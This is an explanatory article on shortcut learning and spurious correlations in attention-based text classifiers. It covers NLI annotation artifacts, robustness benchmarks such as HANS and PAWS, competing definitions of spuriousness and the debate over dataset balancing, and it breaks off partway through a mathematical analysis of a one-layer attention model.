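# Spurious correlations in the attention of text classifiers, and causal methods for removing them

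## How an attention-based text classifier works and where shortcuts appear

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review, or "toxic" or "not toxic" for a comment on a news article. The standard way to build one is to train a neural network on examples that people have labelled. These networks are mostly transformers, which combine the words of a text through an operation called attention. The network takes weighted averages over the words, and training determines how it sets the weights.

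Training strengthens a classifier's reliance on any feature that helps predict the label, including features that are linked to the label only by accident. If the training reviews that mention a certain actor happen to be favourable, the actor's name predicts "positive", even though naming an actor expresses no opinion of the film. Researchers call an association like this, which holds in the training data but is not part of the task, a spurious correlation. A shortcut is a spurious correlation that a trained model uses to make its predictions.

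### From a review to a label

The correct label for the review "Dull Freeman film" is negative. To classify the review, the network first splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words (here, one token per word). For each token it looks up an embedding, a list of several hundred numbers learned in training. Attention by itself does not account for word order, so the network adds to each embedding a second list of numbers that encodes the token's position.

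Then comes the attention layer. It multiplies each token's numbers by three learned matrices and so obtains three shorter lists: a query, a key and a value. Loosely, the query encodes what sort of token this position should draw on, the key encodes what sort of token it is, and the value is the information it passes along. Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, the paper that introduced the transformer, wrote the whole operation as

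$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

The rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the queries, keys and values of the tokens, and $d_k$ is the number of entries in a key. The product $QK^{\top}$ contains a score for every pair of tokens, which is the dot product of one token's query with the other's key (the sum of the products of their matching entries). Without the division by $\sqrt{d_k}$, keys with more entries would give larger scores, and very large scores leave almost no gradient to learn from. The softmax raises $e$ to the power of each score and divides by the total for that row, which gives each token a row of positive attention weights that sum to 1. Multiplying by $V$ averages the values with those weights.

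In this example with invented numbers, the last token, "film", has the query (2, 1, 0, 1). Because $d_k$ is 4, the layer divides each score by $\sqrt{d_k} = 2$.

| Token | Key | Dot product | Divided by 2 | Exponential | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dull | (1, 0, 1, 0) | 2 | 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| Freeman | (1, 1, 0, 1) | 4 | 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| film | (0, 1, 1, −1) | 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

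Suppose for simplicity that each value is a single number, where positive means "positive review", and that the values are −2 for "Dull", +2 for "Freeman" and 0 for "film". The weighted average is 0.245 × (−2) + 0.665 × 2, or about 0.84, so the layer's output leans positive for a review whose only opinion word is "dull". Swapping the weights on "Dull" and "Freeman" gives −0.84. The error occurs because the actor's name has a positive value and also receives a large weight. If its value were neutral, a large weight would only move the average closer to zero.

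A real layer runs several of these computations, called attention heads, in parallel, each with its own matrices and therefore its own weights. The original transformer had eight heads per layer, with keys of 64 numbers, and another matrix merged their outputs. A small feed-forward network then processes each token separately. Attention and the feed-forward network each add their result to the token's existing numbers rather than overwriting them. Layers are stacked, six in the original encoder, so in the upper layers the position that began as "Freeman" already contains information from its neighbours.

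The top of the network has to turn many token representations into one label, and the two common families of model do this differently. BERT, a transformer from Google, puts an extra classification token at the start of every input. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Robust Natural Language Understanding with Residual Attention Debiasing* that this token, which has no meaning of its own, gathers information from all the others in proportion to the attention weights, so skewed attention can directly skew the prediction. An output layer converts the classification token's final numbers into one score per label, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. In the toy example, a positive score that exceeds the negative one by 0.84 means a 70% probability of "positive".

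Generative models such as GPT-2 produce text one token at a time, and during training no position may use the tokens after it. The attention layer enforces this by setting the scores of all later tokens to minus infinity, which the softmax turns into weights of zero. Only the last token can attend to the whole review, so a classifier built on GPT-2 predicts the label from that token's representation. Engineers call this left-to-right mask "causal attention". It is unrelated to causal inference, the statistical study of cause and effect that many remedies for shortcuts borrow from, but paper titles make the two easy to confuse.

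The model has usually already learned general patterns of language from a large body of unlabelled text. Ordinary training on the labelled task, called empirical risk minimisation (ERM), then adjusts all the matrices to minimise the average loss over the training set. The loss on an example is small if the model gave the correct label a high probability. Every example counts equally in the average, and a rule that is right for most of them lowers the loss regardless of why it is right.

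### Two shortcuts

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, inserted actors' names into film reviews so that a name predicted the label, and GPT-2 learned to rely on the names. This kind of shortcut is contained in one or two tokens.

Other shortcuts are spread over the whole input. The best-studied example comes from natural language inference (NLI), a task whose input is two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis. The label is "entailment" if the hypothesis is definitely true given the premise, "contradiction" if it is definitely false, and "neutral" if it might be either. For example, the premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge". A classifier can label this pair correctly by identifying who paid whom, or by checking that every content word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise. For the same premise, the second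 method would also wrongly label the hypothesis "The actor was paid by the judge" as entailment.

The example comes from *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019), which also counted how often the overlap rule works in MNLI, a standard NLI training set of about 393,000 pairs. Among the pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise, 2,158 supported the rule and 261 contradicted it, so the rule is right 89% of the time when it applies. The exceptions are weaker evidence against the rule than they look, because 133 of them have a negation in the premise but not in the hypothesis, and a model can handle those by learning a second crude rule about negation.

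### Why the usual test missed them

Researchers usually test a trained classifier by measuring its accuracy on a random part of the labelled data that was held out of training. This exposes a model that has only memorised its training examples, but it cannot expose a shortcut, because the spurious correlation is about equally strong in both parts of a random split. If the overlap rule is right 89% of the time in the training data, it will be right about 89% of the time in the test data, and a model that uses it will score well.

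Researchers in language processing encountered this problem around 2018. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple classifier on NLI hypotheses alone. An NLI example is usually unanswerable without its premise, so the classifier should have scored about 34%, the share of the most common label. It scored 67% on SNLI, an older NLI dataset from Stanford, and between 52% and 54% on MNLI.

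The clues came from how people wrote the data. For each premise, crowd workers had to quickly write one hypothesis per label. For contradictions they often added a negation, so "nobody", "no", "never" and "nothing" became signs of that label. For entailments they replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal", perhaps because the instructions contained such an example. Neutral hypotheses tended to be long, so length was also a clue. Gururangan and colleagues split the SNLI test set by whether the hypothesis-only classifier had labeled each example correctly. The best of three full NLI models scored 93.4% on the easy part and 72.7% on the hard part. That gap is too large to ignore, though it probably overstates the models' dependence on such clues somewhat, since some easy examples are easy for legitimate reasons (a dog is an animal).

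Later work still finds these clues because the dataset has not changed. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) lists "not", "nobody", "no" and "never" as the top contradiction features of a hypothesis-only model. Having language models write the examples does not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also did well on machine-written data. Those trained on one language model's output worked better on another's than on SNLI, which suggests that the models share habits, as the crowd workers did.

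A hypothesis-only classifier can show that the clues exist. McCoy and colleagues tested whether a full model relies on a particular one by building HANS, a set of 30,000 sentence pairs generated from templates. In nearly every pair, the premise contains all the words of the hypothesis, but only half the pairs are entailments, so the overlap rule fails half the time. BERT, trained on MNLI, scored 84% on MNLI's own test set. On HANS, it was almost perfect on the entailments but classified only 4% to 16% of the non-entailments correctly, depending on the type of overlap. It misclassified every non-entailment that only swapped the subject and object.

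BERT's failures on HANS seem to come mainly from training data that did little to push the model beyond the overlap rule. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 examples built like those in HANS to the training data, BERT's score rose to nearly 100%, which suggests that the transformer is capable of the task, though it still failed on some sentence types that they had held back. Difficulty alone probably doesn't explain the original failures. Crowd workers did find HANS harder than MNLI, with 76% accuracy, but their errors fell about equally on both labels, unlike the errors that the overlap rule would produce.

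By 2020, researchers had reported similar cases across machine learning, and *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) grouped them under the name "shortcut learning". Its toy example is a network that learns to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to guessing once the positions varied, because it had learned location instead of shape. Location, shape and even the number of white pixels all fit the training data, and nothing in that data marks shape as the intended answer. Only different data can distinguish them, which is the argument for out-of-distribution tests, where the training set's spurious correlations are absent or reversed.

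### The tests that recur in this literature

HANS is the usual out-of-distribution test for models trained on MNLI. A model that answers "entailment" every time scores 50% on it, so scores in the fifties mean very little.

FEVER is a fact-checking dataset in which the model decides whether a passage of evidence supports a claim, refutes it or is insufficient. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019), Schuster, Shah and colleagues found that BERT reached 61.7% accuracy from the claim alone, against 33.3% for guessing, largely because phrases such as "did not" mark refuted claims. They built the FEVER-Symmetric test to make those phrases uninformative. For example, one original pair has the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor and evidence that he is English. They added a claim that he is American, with evidence that he is American. Pairing each claim with each piece of evidence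 gives two supported and two refuted cases, so every phrase in a claim occurs equally often with both labels. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) reports results on both versions of the test.

QQP consists of about 400,000 pairs of questions from Quora, and the task is to decide whether the two questions mean the same thing. Word overlap is a good guide here too, but PAWS makes it useless by reordering words, as in "Can a bad person become good?" and "Can a good person become bad?" Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, report that BERT trained on QQP scores above 90% on QQP but 33% on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions. About 31% of those pairs are true paraphrases, so BERT did hardly better than a classifier that labels every pair a paraphrase.

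The CivilComments test set, by contrast, keeps the training set's correlations, and the scoring reveals a model's reliance on them. The dataset contains about 450,000 online comments, each labelled as toxic or not and marked with which of eight demographic identities it mentions, such as female, Muslim or Black. Mentions of some identities correlate with toxicity, so a model can learn to treat the mention itself as evidence of toxicity. The benchmark collection *WILDS* (2020) therefore divides the comments by identity and label into 16 partly overlapping groups and scores a model by its accuracy on its worst group.

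This measure, worst-group accuracy, applies wherever someone can name the spurious feature. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) used it on MNLI with six groups, one for each of the three labels with and without a negation word. BERT's accuracy was 82.5% on average but 65.7% in its worst group. The smallest group, entailments that contain a negation, made up 1,521 of 206,175 training examples. In a test set with the same proportions, a model could misclassify that entire group and lose less than one percentage point of average accuracy.

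The table gives BERT's scores after ordinary training. The first three rows are the baselines that Wang and colleagues list, and the last is from *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026).

| Training set | Test | Score on data from the training source | Score on the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | HANS | 84.8% | 60.2% |
| FEVER | FEVER-Symmetric | 87.0% | 57.7% |
| QQP | PAWS | 88.4 (F1) | 44.0 (F1) |
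| CivilComments | Worst of 16 groups | 92.6% (average) | 59.0% |

F1 combines the share of reported paraphrases that are real with the share of real paraphrases that the model finds, so the PAWS row is not comparable with the 33% accuracy above. Baselines also vary between studies. BERT's score on HANS is 60.2% here, but about 55% when averaged from McCoy and colleagues' figures and about 52% in Ravuru and Srivastava. In that last study, RoBERTa, a more thoroughly pretrained relative of BERT, reached 74.5% without any remedy. A remedy's HANS score therefore means little without the baseline for the same model in the same study.

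Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups that someone thought to define, so it can miss other shortcuts. Ravuru and Srivastava automatically searched CivilComments for surface patterns that predict the label, and three of the ten they kept had no counterpart among the eight identities. One of those three was how often a comment uses "you" and related words.

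## What makes a correlation spurious

If a correlation is spurious when it is not part of the task, someone still has to decide what the task includes. That is easy for an actor's name in a film review but harder for "not" in an NLI hypothesis. Crowd workers overused "not" when they wrote contradictions, but nobody can label "The man is not asleep" correctly while ignoring the word.

In statistics, a correlation between two variables is spurious if neither causes the other and it comes from coincidence or a common cause. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, analysed 65 machine-learning papers and found that very few relied on causal theory. Researchers instead objected to a correlation because it was irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, was not one a person would use, or did harm. All four objections apply to a well-known classifier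 that detected pneumonia partly from a metal token that technicians place on the patient before an X-ray, but a correlation can also raise only some of them. For example, a toxicity classifier could rely on identity terms and treat some groups unfairly while staying accurate on new comments from the same website.

Formal definitions can be just as unclear. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey, defines a spurious attribute as one that is "non-predictive" of the label. Taken literally, this excludes the attributes that cause the problem, since a model would not learn to rely on an attribute that predicted nothing in the training data. "Non-predictive" presumably means that the attribute does not determine the label, which is a different claim and needs different evidence.

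### Three notions under one name

Much of the confusion comes from using one term for three things.

- **An association in the data.** The label is more or less common among texts with the feature than among texts in general: $P(y \mid a) \neq P(y)$. Anyone with the dataset can check this by counting.
- **Irrelevance to the true label.** Changing the feature would leave the correct label as it was. This is a fact about the language and the task, and no amount of counting establishes it.
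- **Use by a trained model.** Changing the feature changes the model's prediction. This is a fact about one model, and finding it out takes an experiment on that model.

The word "excellent" is associated with positive reviews, and models use it, but it is hardly irrelevant to sentiment. Models also don't always use a feature that is strongly associated with a label. Ravuru and Srivastava test for use by editing a feature out of a text and checking whether the prediction changes. They looked at MNLI pairs with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis. The odds of a contradiction were about ten times as high with this pattern as without it, yet neither BERT nor RoBERTa relied on it. BERT did rely on three other signs of contradiction that RoBERTa, trained on the same data, did not use.

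The definitions below differ mainly in which of these notions they start from.

### Competency problems: no single word should predict the label

Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021), in *Competency Problems*, start from the association and propose the strictest rule. In a task that requires understanding language, they argue, every correlation between a simple feature and the label is spurious. Writing $x_i$ for the presence of word $i$, and $|\mathcal{Y}|$ for the number of labels, the rule is

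$$p(y \mid x_i) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{Y}|}\quad\text{for every word } i \text{ and label } y.$$

"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" defines a competency problem as a task in which no single word, taken alone, gives information about the label. The paper's reasoning is that a competent speaker knows "amazing" can occur in a negated, sarcastic or metaphorical sentence, and so would label a review by how its words combine rather than by that word alone.

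Real datasets violate the rule, and Gardner and colleagues model the violation as rejection sampling. Suppose there are two labels, and a writer draws examples from an unbiased source in which half of the texts containing a word have each label. Whenever the word comes with label 0, the writer discards the example with probability $r$ and draws again. All of the label-1 examples survive, but only a share $1-r$ of the label-0 examples do. Among the surviving texts with the word, the share with label 1 is therefore

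$$\frac{1}{1+(1-r)}=\frac{1}{2-r}.$$

This is one half when $r=0$ and two thirds when $r=0.5$. Gardner and colleagues do not offer the model as a psychological account of how people write. Since $r$ does not shrink as the dataset grows, more data from the same writers does not remove the bias and only makes it easier to detect.

Detecting it takes a standard test of a proportion. If $\hat p$ is the share of a word's $n$ occurrences that have a given label, and $p_0$ is the share expected without bias, then

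$$z=\frac{\hat p-p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}.$$

NLI has three labels, so $p_0 = 1/3$. For a word seen 1,000 times, half of them with one label, the numerator is 0.167 and the denominator is $\sqrt{0.222/1000}\approx 0.0149$, which gives a $z$ of about 11. Gardner and colleagues tested 28,000 SNLI words and lowered the significance threshold to account for the number of tests, so a word needs a $z$ of roughly 5 to count as an artifact. A word with the same label proportion but only 100 occurrences would have a $z$ of 3.5 and would not be counted.

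"Nobody" is the extreme case. *Stubborn Lexical Bias in Data and Models* (Serrano, Dodge and Smith, 2023) counts 2,368 SNLI training examples with the word that are contradictions and 13 that are not, which gives a $z$ of about 68. But a frequent word can have a large $z$ with only a small bias. A word with 100,000 occurrences crosses the threshold if 34.1% of them have one label, instead of 33.3%. That is why "for" and "to" have the highest scores for "neutral" in SNLI.

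To see whether models pick up such slight biases, Gardner and colleagues gave trained models one-word inputs and compared the 50 highest-scoring words for each label with the 50 lowest-scoring. On SNLI, an ALBERT model (a compact relative of BERT) assigned the associated label 8 to 15 percentage points more probability for the high-scoring words than for the low-scoring ones. For a RoBERTa model trained on RTE, a much smaller NLI dataset, the difference was about 2 points. As Gardner and colleagues acknowledge, one-word inputs are unlike anything in the training data, so the test shows that a word biases the model toward a label, but not how much the word affects the prediction for a full sentence.

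### Counterfactual invariance: changing the feature should not change the prediction

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from irrelevance. Practitioners often test a classifier by changing something that should not matter, such as "tasty Mexican food" to "tasty Indian food", and looking for a change in the prediction. To formalise this, the analyst names the thing that should not matter, $Z$. Write $X(z)$ for the text as it would have been if $Z$ had taken the value $z$ and everything else had stayed the same. A classifier $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

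$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z'))\quad\text{for all values } z, z'.$$

Researchers have to judge that $Z$ is irrelevant before they apply the theory, because nothing in the data identifies it. They can then use the theory to derive what follows from that judgement.

The practical difficulty is that each text exists in only one version, so nobody observes both $X(z)$ and $X(z')$. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that are testable on ordinary data, and these depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text. If shoppers read a product review and then vote on whether it is helpful, the text causes the label. If a viewer settles on a star rating and then writes a review to explain it, the label causes the text, which they call the anti-causal direction. In both graphs the text $X$ has three parts, and $Y$ is the label:

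```
TEXT CAUSES LABEL                  LABEL CAUSES TEXT (anti-causal)

Z --> part only Z affects          Z --> part only Z affects
Z --> shared part --> Y            Z --> shared part <-- Y
      Z-free part --> Y                  Z-free part <-- Y
Z - - - - - - - - - - Y            Z - - - - - - - - - - Y
```

The arrows represent causal effects. The dashed line represents an association between $Z$ and the label where neither causes the other. This association can arise in two ways.

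Two processes can create a spurious correlation between a feature $Z$ and the label. One is confounding, in which an unrecorded common cause influences both. For example, a shop's book customers may be cheerier than its clothing customers, and so write more positive reviews and give more "helpful" votes. Sentiment then predicts helpfulness even if it does not make a review more helpful. If the dataset records the common cause, backdoor adjustment can correct for it by averaging over its values. The other process is selection, in which $Z$ and the label both affect whether an example enters the dataset. Suppose a dataset includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. Horror will then predict high ratings in the dataset, even if horror films in general are no better than others.

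An invariant classifier can use only the $Z$-free part of the text, so whether its predictions correlate with $Z$ depends on whether that part does. Veitch and colleagues determine this from the graphs. In the table, $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and "$\mid Y$" means "among texts with the same label".

| Direction | Source of the dashed line | What an invariant classifier satisfies |
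|---|---|---|
| Label causes text | Confounding or selection | $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ |
| Text causes label | Confounding only | $f(X)\perp Z$ |
| Text causes label | Selection only, association purely spurious | $f(X)\perp Z\mid Y$ |

Choosing the wrong condition can penalise a correct classifier. In the anti-causal case, for example, 70% of romantic-comedy reviews might be positive but only 50% of horror reviews. A flawless classifier predicts "positive" at those rates, so its predictions correlate with genre, and forcing the rates to be equal would introduce errors. Comparing genres separately within positive reviews and within negative reviews does not penalise this classifier.

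When the text causes the label and the association comes from confounding, comparing texts with the same label is misleading. The $Z$-free part of the text and $Z$ are independent overall, but among reviews with many "helpful" votes, a poorly written one probably got its votes because its audience was generous. Holding the label fixed thus creates a correlation between the two. When the association comes from selection, the two are already correlated overall, because the way the data entered the sample links $Z$ to the label and, through it, to the $Z$-free part. Holding the label fixed removes this correlation if the association is "purely spurious", meaning that the $Z$-free part and $Z$ together contain everything the text reveals about the label.

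Veitch and colleagues tested this by training BERT with an added penalty for violating one condition or the other. In an anti-causal dataset of product reviews, they attached meaningless suffixes to common words so that the suffix predicted the rating. When the suffix changed, the best model with the matching penalty changed its predicted label on 1.4% of reviews, compared with 2.8% with the mismatched penalty, which also reduced accuracy much more. On real reviews with the label "helpful", BERT without a penalty did worse than chance once the correlation between sentiment and helpfulness had reversed strongly enough. The matching penalty prevented most of that loss but somewhat reduced accuracy on data like the training set. In one anti-causal experiment, the mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to the irrelevant change than it was with no penalty.

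A classifier can meet the condition without being invariant, because the condition concerns averages over many texts, and changes to individual predictions can cancel out. An invariant classifier does not use the shared part of the text, even where that part would help in every setting, so it is the safest choice only when the shared part adds nothing.

### Features that are necessary but not sufficient

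Joshi, Pan and He (2022) argue in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* that researchers apply the label "spurious" to features that have little in common. Replacing "Spielberg" with another director in "Spielberg's new film is brilliant" doesn't change the sentiment. But the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time", and removing "not" would remove the contradiction.

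They separate the two with a pair of probabilities from the theory of causation. Let $F$ be 1 if a text contains the feature and 0 if it does not, let $c$ be the rest of the text, and let $Y$ be the correct label. Write $Y_1$ for the label that would be correct with the feature in place, and $Y_0$ for the one that would be correct with something else there. The probability of necessity is

$$\mathrm{PN}=P\big(Y_0\neq y \;\big|\; F=1,\;Y=y,\;c\big),$$

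the chance that a text with the feature and label $y$ would lose that label if something else took the feature's place. The probability of sufficiency is

$$\mathrm{PS}=P\big(Y_1=y \;\big|\; F=0,\;Y\neq y,\;c\big),$$

the chance that a text without the feature, and with another label, would gain label $y$ if someone put the feature in. Averaging over contexts gives one pair of values per feature and label. Joshi and colleagues define spuriousness as $1-\mathrm{PS}$, and concede that this may make every feature spurious to some degree, since context can always interfere. In practice PN does the sorting. A feature with low PN and low PS is irrelevant, whereas one with high PN and low PS is necessary but not sufficient.

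Word overlap in NLI is a less obvious example. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "teacher" in the hypothesis, or "paid" with "liked", makes the pair neutral, and only a near-synonym keeps the entailment. Overlap therefore has high PN for entailment, although the subject-object swaps in HANS show that it is far from sufficient. PN also depends on which replacements count as fair. Joshi and colleagues suggest having a language model propose the replacements and people label the results, which makes PN laborious to measure. For most features they rely on judgement.

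Their experiments compared overlap with an irrelevant feature, a "!!" that they added to MNLI hypotheses so that it went with the neutral label 90% of the time. They first balanced the labels within each group of examples, then trained RoBERTa-large on one group and tested it on the other. With "!!", the choice of training group made little difference. With overlap, a model trained on high-overlap pairs did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap did not predict the label in its training data. This is probably because the two groups require different skills. High-overlap entailments often depend on recognizing a synonym, while low-overlap ones may need world knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold.

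Deleting the feature from the model's internal representations gave worse results. After a projection method largely removed overlap, accuracy fell sharply on high-overlap pairs that are not entailments. Removing "!!" did no comparable harm. Balancing away or deleting an irrelevant feature is therefore safe, but the model has to learn how a necessary feature combines with the rest of the sentence.

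RoBERTa-large classified 56.2% of the HANS non-entailments correctly, but 93.6% of the high-overlap non-entailments in MNLI's development set. BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. The HANS sentences contain passives and adverbs such as "probably" that are rare in MNLI, so the models may fail on HANS partly because the grammar is unfamiliar, and not only because they rely on word overlap.

### Four hard cases

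The definitions agree about an actor's name and part company after that.

| Feature | Statistical rule | Counterfactual invariance | Necessity and sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor's name in a film review | Spurious if it predicts the label | Spurious: swapping names should change nothing | Irrelevant, with rare exceptions |
| "Not" in an NLI hypothesis | Spurious if it predicts the label | Depends on what the analyst changes | Necessary, not sufficient |
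| "Excellent" in a review | Spurious if it predicts the label | Not spurious: no reason to demand invariance | Close to sufficient |
| Identity term in a comment | Spurious if it predicts the label | Spurious when one group replaces another | Usually irrelevant, sometimes necessary |

The exceptions for names are sentences such as "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic", in which a title expresses the opinion.

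"Not" is a difficult case because changing the negation can mean two different things. Deleting the word from a finished sentence often changes the correct label, so a classifier should not be invariant to that. Veitch and colleagues, however, treat MNLI as anti-causal, because the crowd workers had a label before they wrote, and let $Z$ stand for whether the writer meant to use a negation. Changing $Z$ then keeps the label fixed and changes only the wording, for instance "The man is awake" instead of "The man is not asleep". Invariance to this change is reasonable and would not make a perfect classifier less accurate. When they applied the matching penalty, BERT's worst-group accuracy on MNLI rose substantially with only a small loss overall. According to the survey *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021), negation is not associated with contradiction in text written under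 more natural conditions.

The statistical rule classifies the correlation between "excellent" and positive labels as spurious, a classification few practitioners would accept. Adding the word to a lukewarm review will often make the review positive, which is what sufficiency means. Its necessity varies more, because a long rave would still be positive without the word, but "The film was excellent" would not.

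Identity terms predict toxicity because the groups they name are often the targets of harassment, not because of what the terms mean (Wang and Culotta, 2020, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*). In most comments, replacing one group with another should not affect the label. But an identity term is sometimes necessary for a comment to be toxic, because replacing it with a word that doesn't name a group can turn an attack into a harmless complaint, such as "I hate Mondays". Cases like this may be less common than the theory suggests. Wang and Culotta asked two annotators to sort strongly predictive words into genuine and spurious, according to whether the word would be a determining factor in the label, and the two agreed on 96% of them. They disagreed mostly about slang and abbreviations.

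### The dispute over balancing datasets

If every word that predicts a label is spurious, the obvious remedy is to balance the data until none does. The case for doing so has four steps:

1. Context can reverse what any word contributes to the label.
2. A dataset that tests understanding should therefore not let any single word predict the label.
3. All correlations between single words and labels are alike in this respect.
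4. Balancing the training data will stop models from relying on them.

Context can reverse a word's contribution, but the inference that individual words should therefore be uninformative is disputed. Eisenstein (2022) examined it with a toy grammar in *Informativeness and Invariance*. Each sentence has a target ("the pizza"), a linking phrase that is either plain ("was") or negated ("wasn't"), and an adjective ("delicious"). Suppose that writers negate 10% of the time, in positive and negative reviews alike. Then 90% of the sentences with a positive adjective are positive, even though no writer is biased and there is no confounder. The adjective and the linking phrase would both be uninformative about sentiment only if writers said "wasn't disappointing" exactly as often as "was delicious". A larger grammar adds more such constraints, so uninformative words will be extremely rare outside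 a toy example.

Gardner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They accept that "amazing" legitimately predicts positive sentiment in real reviews, and that someone who only wants an accurate sentiment classifier should use it. Their rule is for people who want to find out whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment, so much of the disagreement is about what the classifier is for. The rule is a defensible standard for a test set, though nearly impossible to meet, but a deployed classifier that followed it would ignore too much.

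Some word-label correlations are more likely than others to break in a new setting. If reviewers happen to like pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" predict a positive review. Eisenstein notes that it is easy to imagine reviewers who dislike pizza, but hard to imagine reviewers who use "amazing" as a criticism. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" also leaves the sentiment unchanged, while replacing "amazing" with "greasy" reverses it. How often people mention a topic varies much more between settings than what words mean, so a correlation that depends on frequency is more likely to break.

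The toy grammar shows that the statistical and causal criteria are logically independent. "Pizza" can predict the label while having no effect on it. When negation is perfectly balanced, "delicious" predicts nothing, yet replacing it with "disappointing" still flips the label. Eisenstein concludes that no definition of spuriousness is meaningful without knowledge of the task. This applies to causal definitions too, since negation and adjectives play parallel roles in the toy grammar, and neither criterion explains why researchers worry about "not" rather than "delicious".

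Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, accept for the sake of argument that single-word correlations are spurious, but criticise balancing as a way to remove them. Consider a training set of four reviews: "very good" and "not bad" are positive, "very bad" and "not good" are negative. The set is balanced because every word occurs once with each label. A model can still memorise the four word pairs, and will then misread "not very good" because it contains "very good". The argument against single-word correlations applies equally to pairs, and then to longer phrases. Yet balancing all phrases up to the length of the longest text would leave nothing to learn. They leave open whether balancing up to some intermediate phrase length could remove the spurious correlations and keep enough signal.

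That dilemma is less damaging than it sounds, because Gardner and colleagues never proposed balancing long phrases, and Schwartz and Stanovsky acknowledge that balancing removes some spurious correlations and can improve generalisation. The dilemma is a stronger objection to automatic filters that discard whatever a strong model classifies easily, since stronger models will detect subtler patterns to discard. *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2022) uses a milder filter, building a dataset batch by batch and rejecting new examples that contain features that have already become biased.

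Schwartz and Stanovsky also doubt that fully balancing a dataset would be desirable. Readers constantly fill in missing context with defaults, such as that people are happy to receive a gift, and a model trained on fully balanced data might never learn them. They make an exception for social biases, where they want no default, so identity terms in a toxicity dataset should still be balanced. Other defaults can also mislead. They gave a RoBERTa sentiment classifier the sentence "To my great surprise, the movie turned out different than what I thought", which does not reveal whether the surprise was pleasant. The classifier labeled it "positive" with 99.99% confidence. They would prefer a model that can abstain or ask for more information.

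Serrano and colleagues tested whether balancing stops models from relying on single words. They weighted the training examples so that thousands of words at once would predict the label as little as possible. This worked on SNLI, QQP and QNLI (a question-answering dataset recast as sentence pairs), but not on MNLI. They then compared a model's accuracy on examples where a biased word appears with its usual label and examples where it appears with an unusual one. Reweighting made RoBERTa-large models somewhat less biased, but strong evidence of bias remained. Models without pretraining also showed bias, so pretraining cannot be the whole explanation. The comparison may slightly overstate the bias, since examples with unusual labels could simply be harder.

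The word "nobody" illustrates a possible reason for the result. In SNLI, 13 examples containing it are not contradictions, and balancing the word exactly would require giving each of them about 364 times the weight of a contradiction. This reweighting corrects the proportions but adds no variety, and a large model can memorise 13 sentences. Serrano and colleagues also found that balancing single words had strengthened the associations between word pairs and labels, much as one would expect from Schwartz and Stanovsky's argument.

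*Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness* (2024) shows that balancing a dataset is not equivalent to removing an arrow from its causal graph. The balanced data may not fit the intended graph, and a penalty derived from that graph, like those of Veitch and colleagues, may then work badly. Serrano and colleagues conclude that reducing bias is not purely a data problem and may require changing the model.

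## How attention learns to favour tokens that correlate with the label

Serrano and colleagues reweighted their training data, but their models still had strong biases toward single words, so it helps to know how training produces such biases. The mathematics is too hard for a full-sized transformer, but several groups have worked it out for classifiers with a single attention layer, and they largely agree on the order of events. The network first learns which label each token tends to go with, while attention is still almost uniform. Attention then shifts to the tokens with the strongest associations, whether or not they are relevant to the task.

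### A classifier small enough to analyse

Wu, Shevchenko and colleagues (2025), in *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens*, analysed a classifier with one attention head and two labels, $y=+1$ for positive and $y=-1$ for negative. A text has $T$ tokens $x_1,\dots,x_T$, each with an embedding $E_{x_i}$. The classification token has an embedding $p$, which serves as the query, and a fixed vector $v$ of length 1 turns the layer's output into a prediction. The model computes four things:

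- the logit of each token, $a_i = p^\top E_{x_i}$, which determines how much attention the token gets;
- its attention weight, $q_i = e^{a_i}/\sum_j e^{a_j}$;
- its score, $s_i = v^\top E_{x_i}$, which is positive if the token counts towards the positive label and negative if it counts against it;
- the output, $f=\sum_i q_i s_i$, the weighted average of the scores. The prediction is "positive" if $f>0$.

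The model has no positional encodings, no feed-forward network and no separate key and value matrices, so a token has the same logit and the same score in every text.

Training minimises the average of the logistic loss, $\log(1+e^{-yf})$, which is small when $f$ is large and has the same sign as $y$. The derivative of the loss with respect to $f$ is $-y\,g$, where

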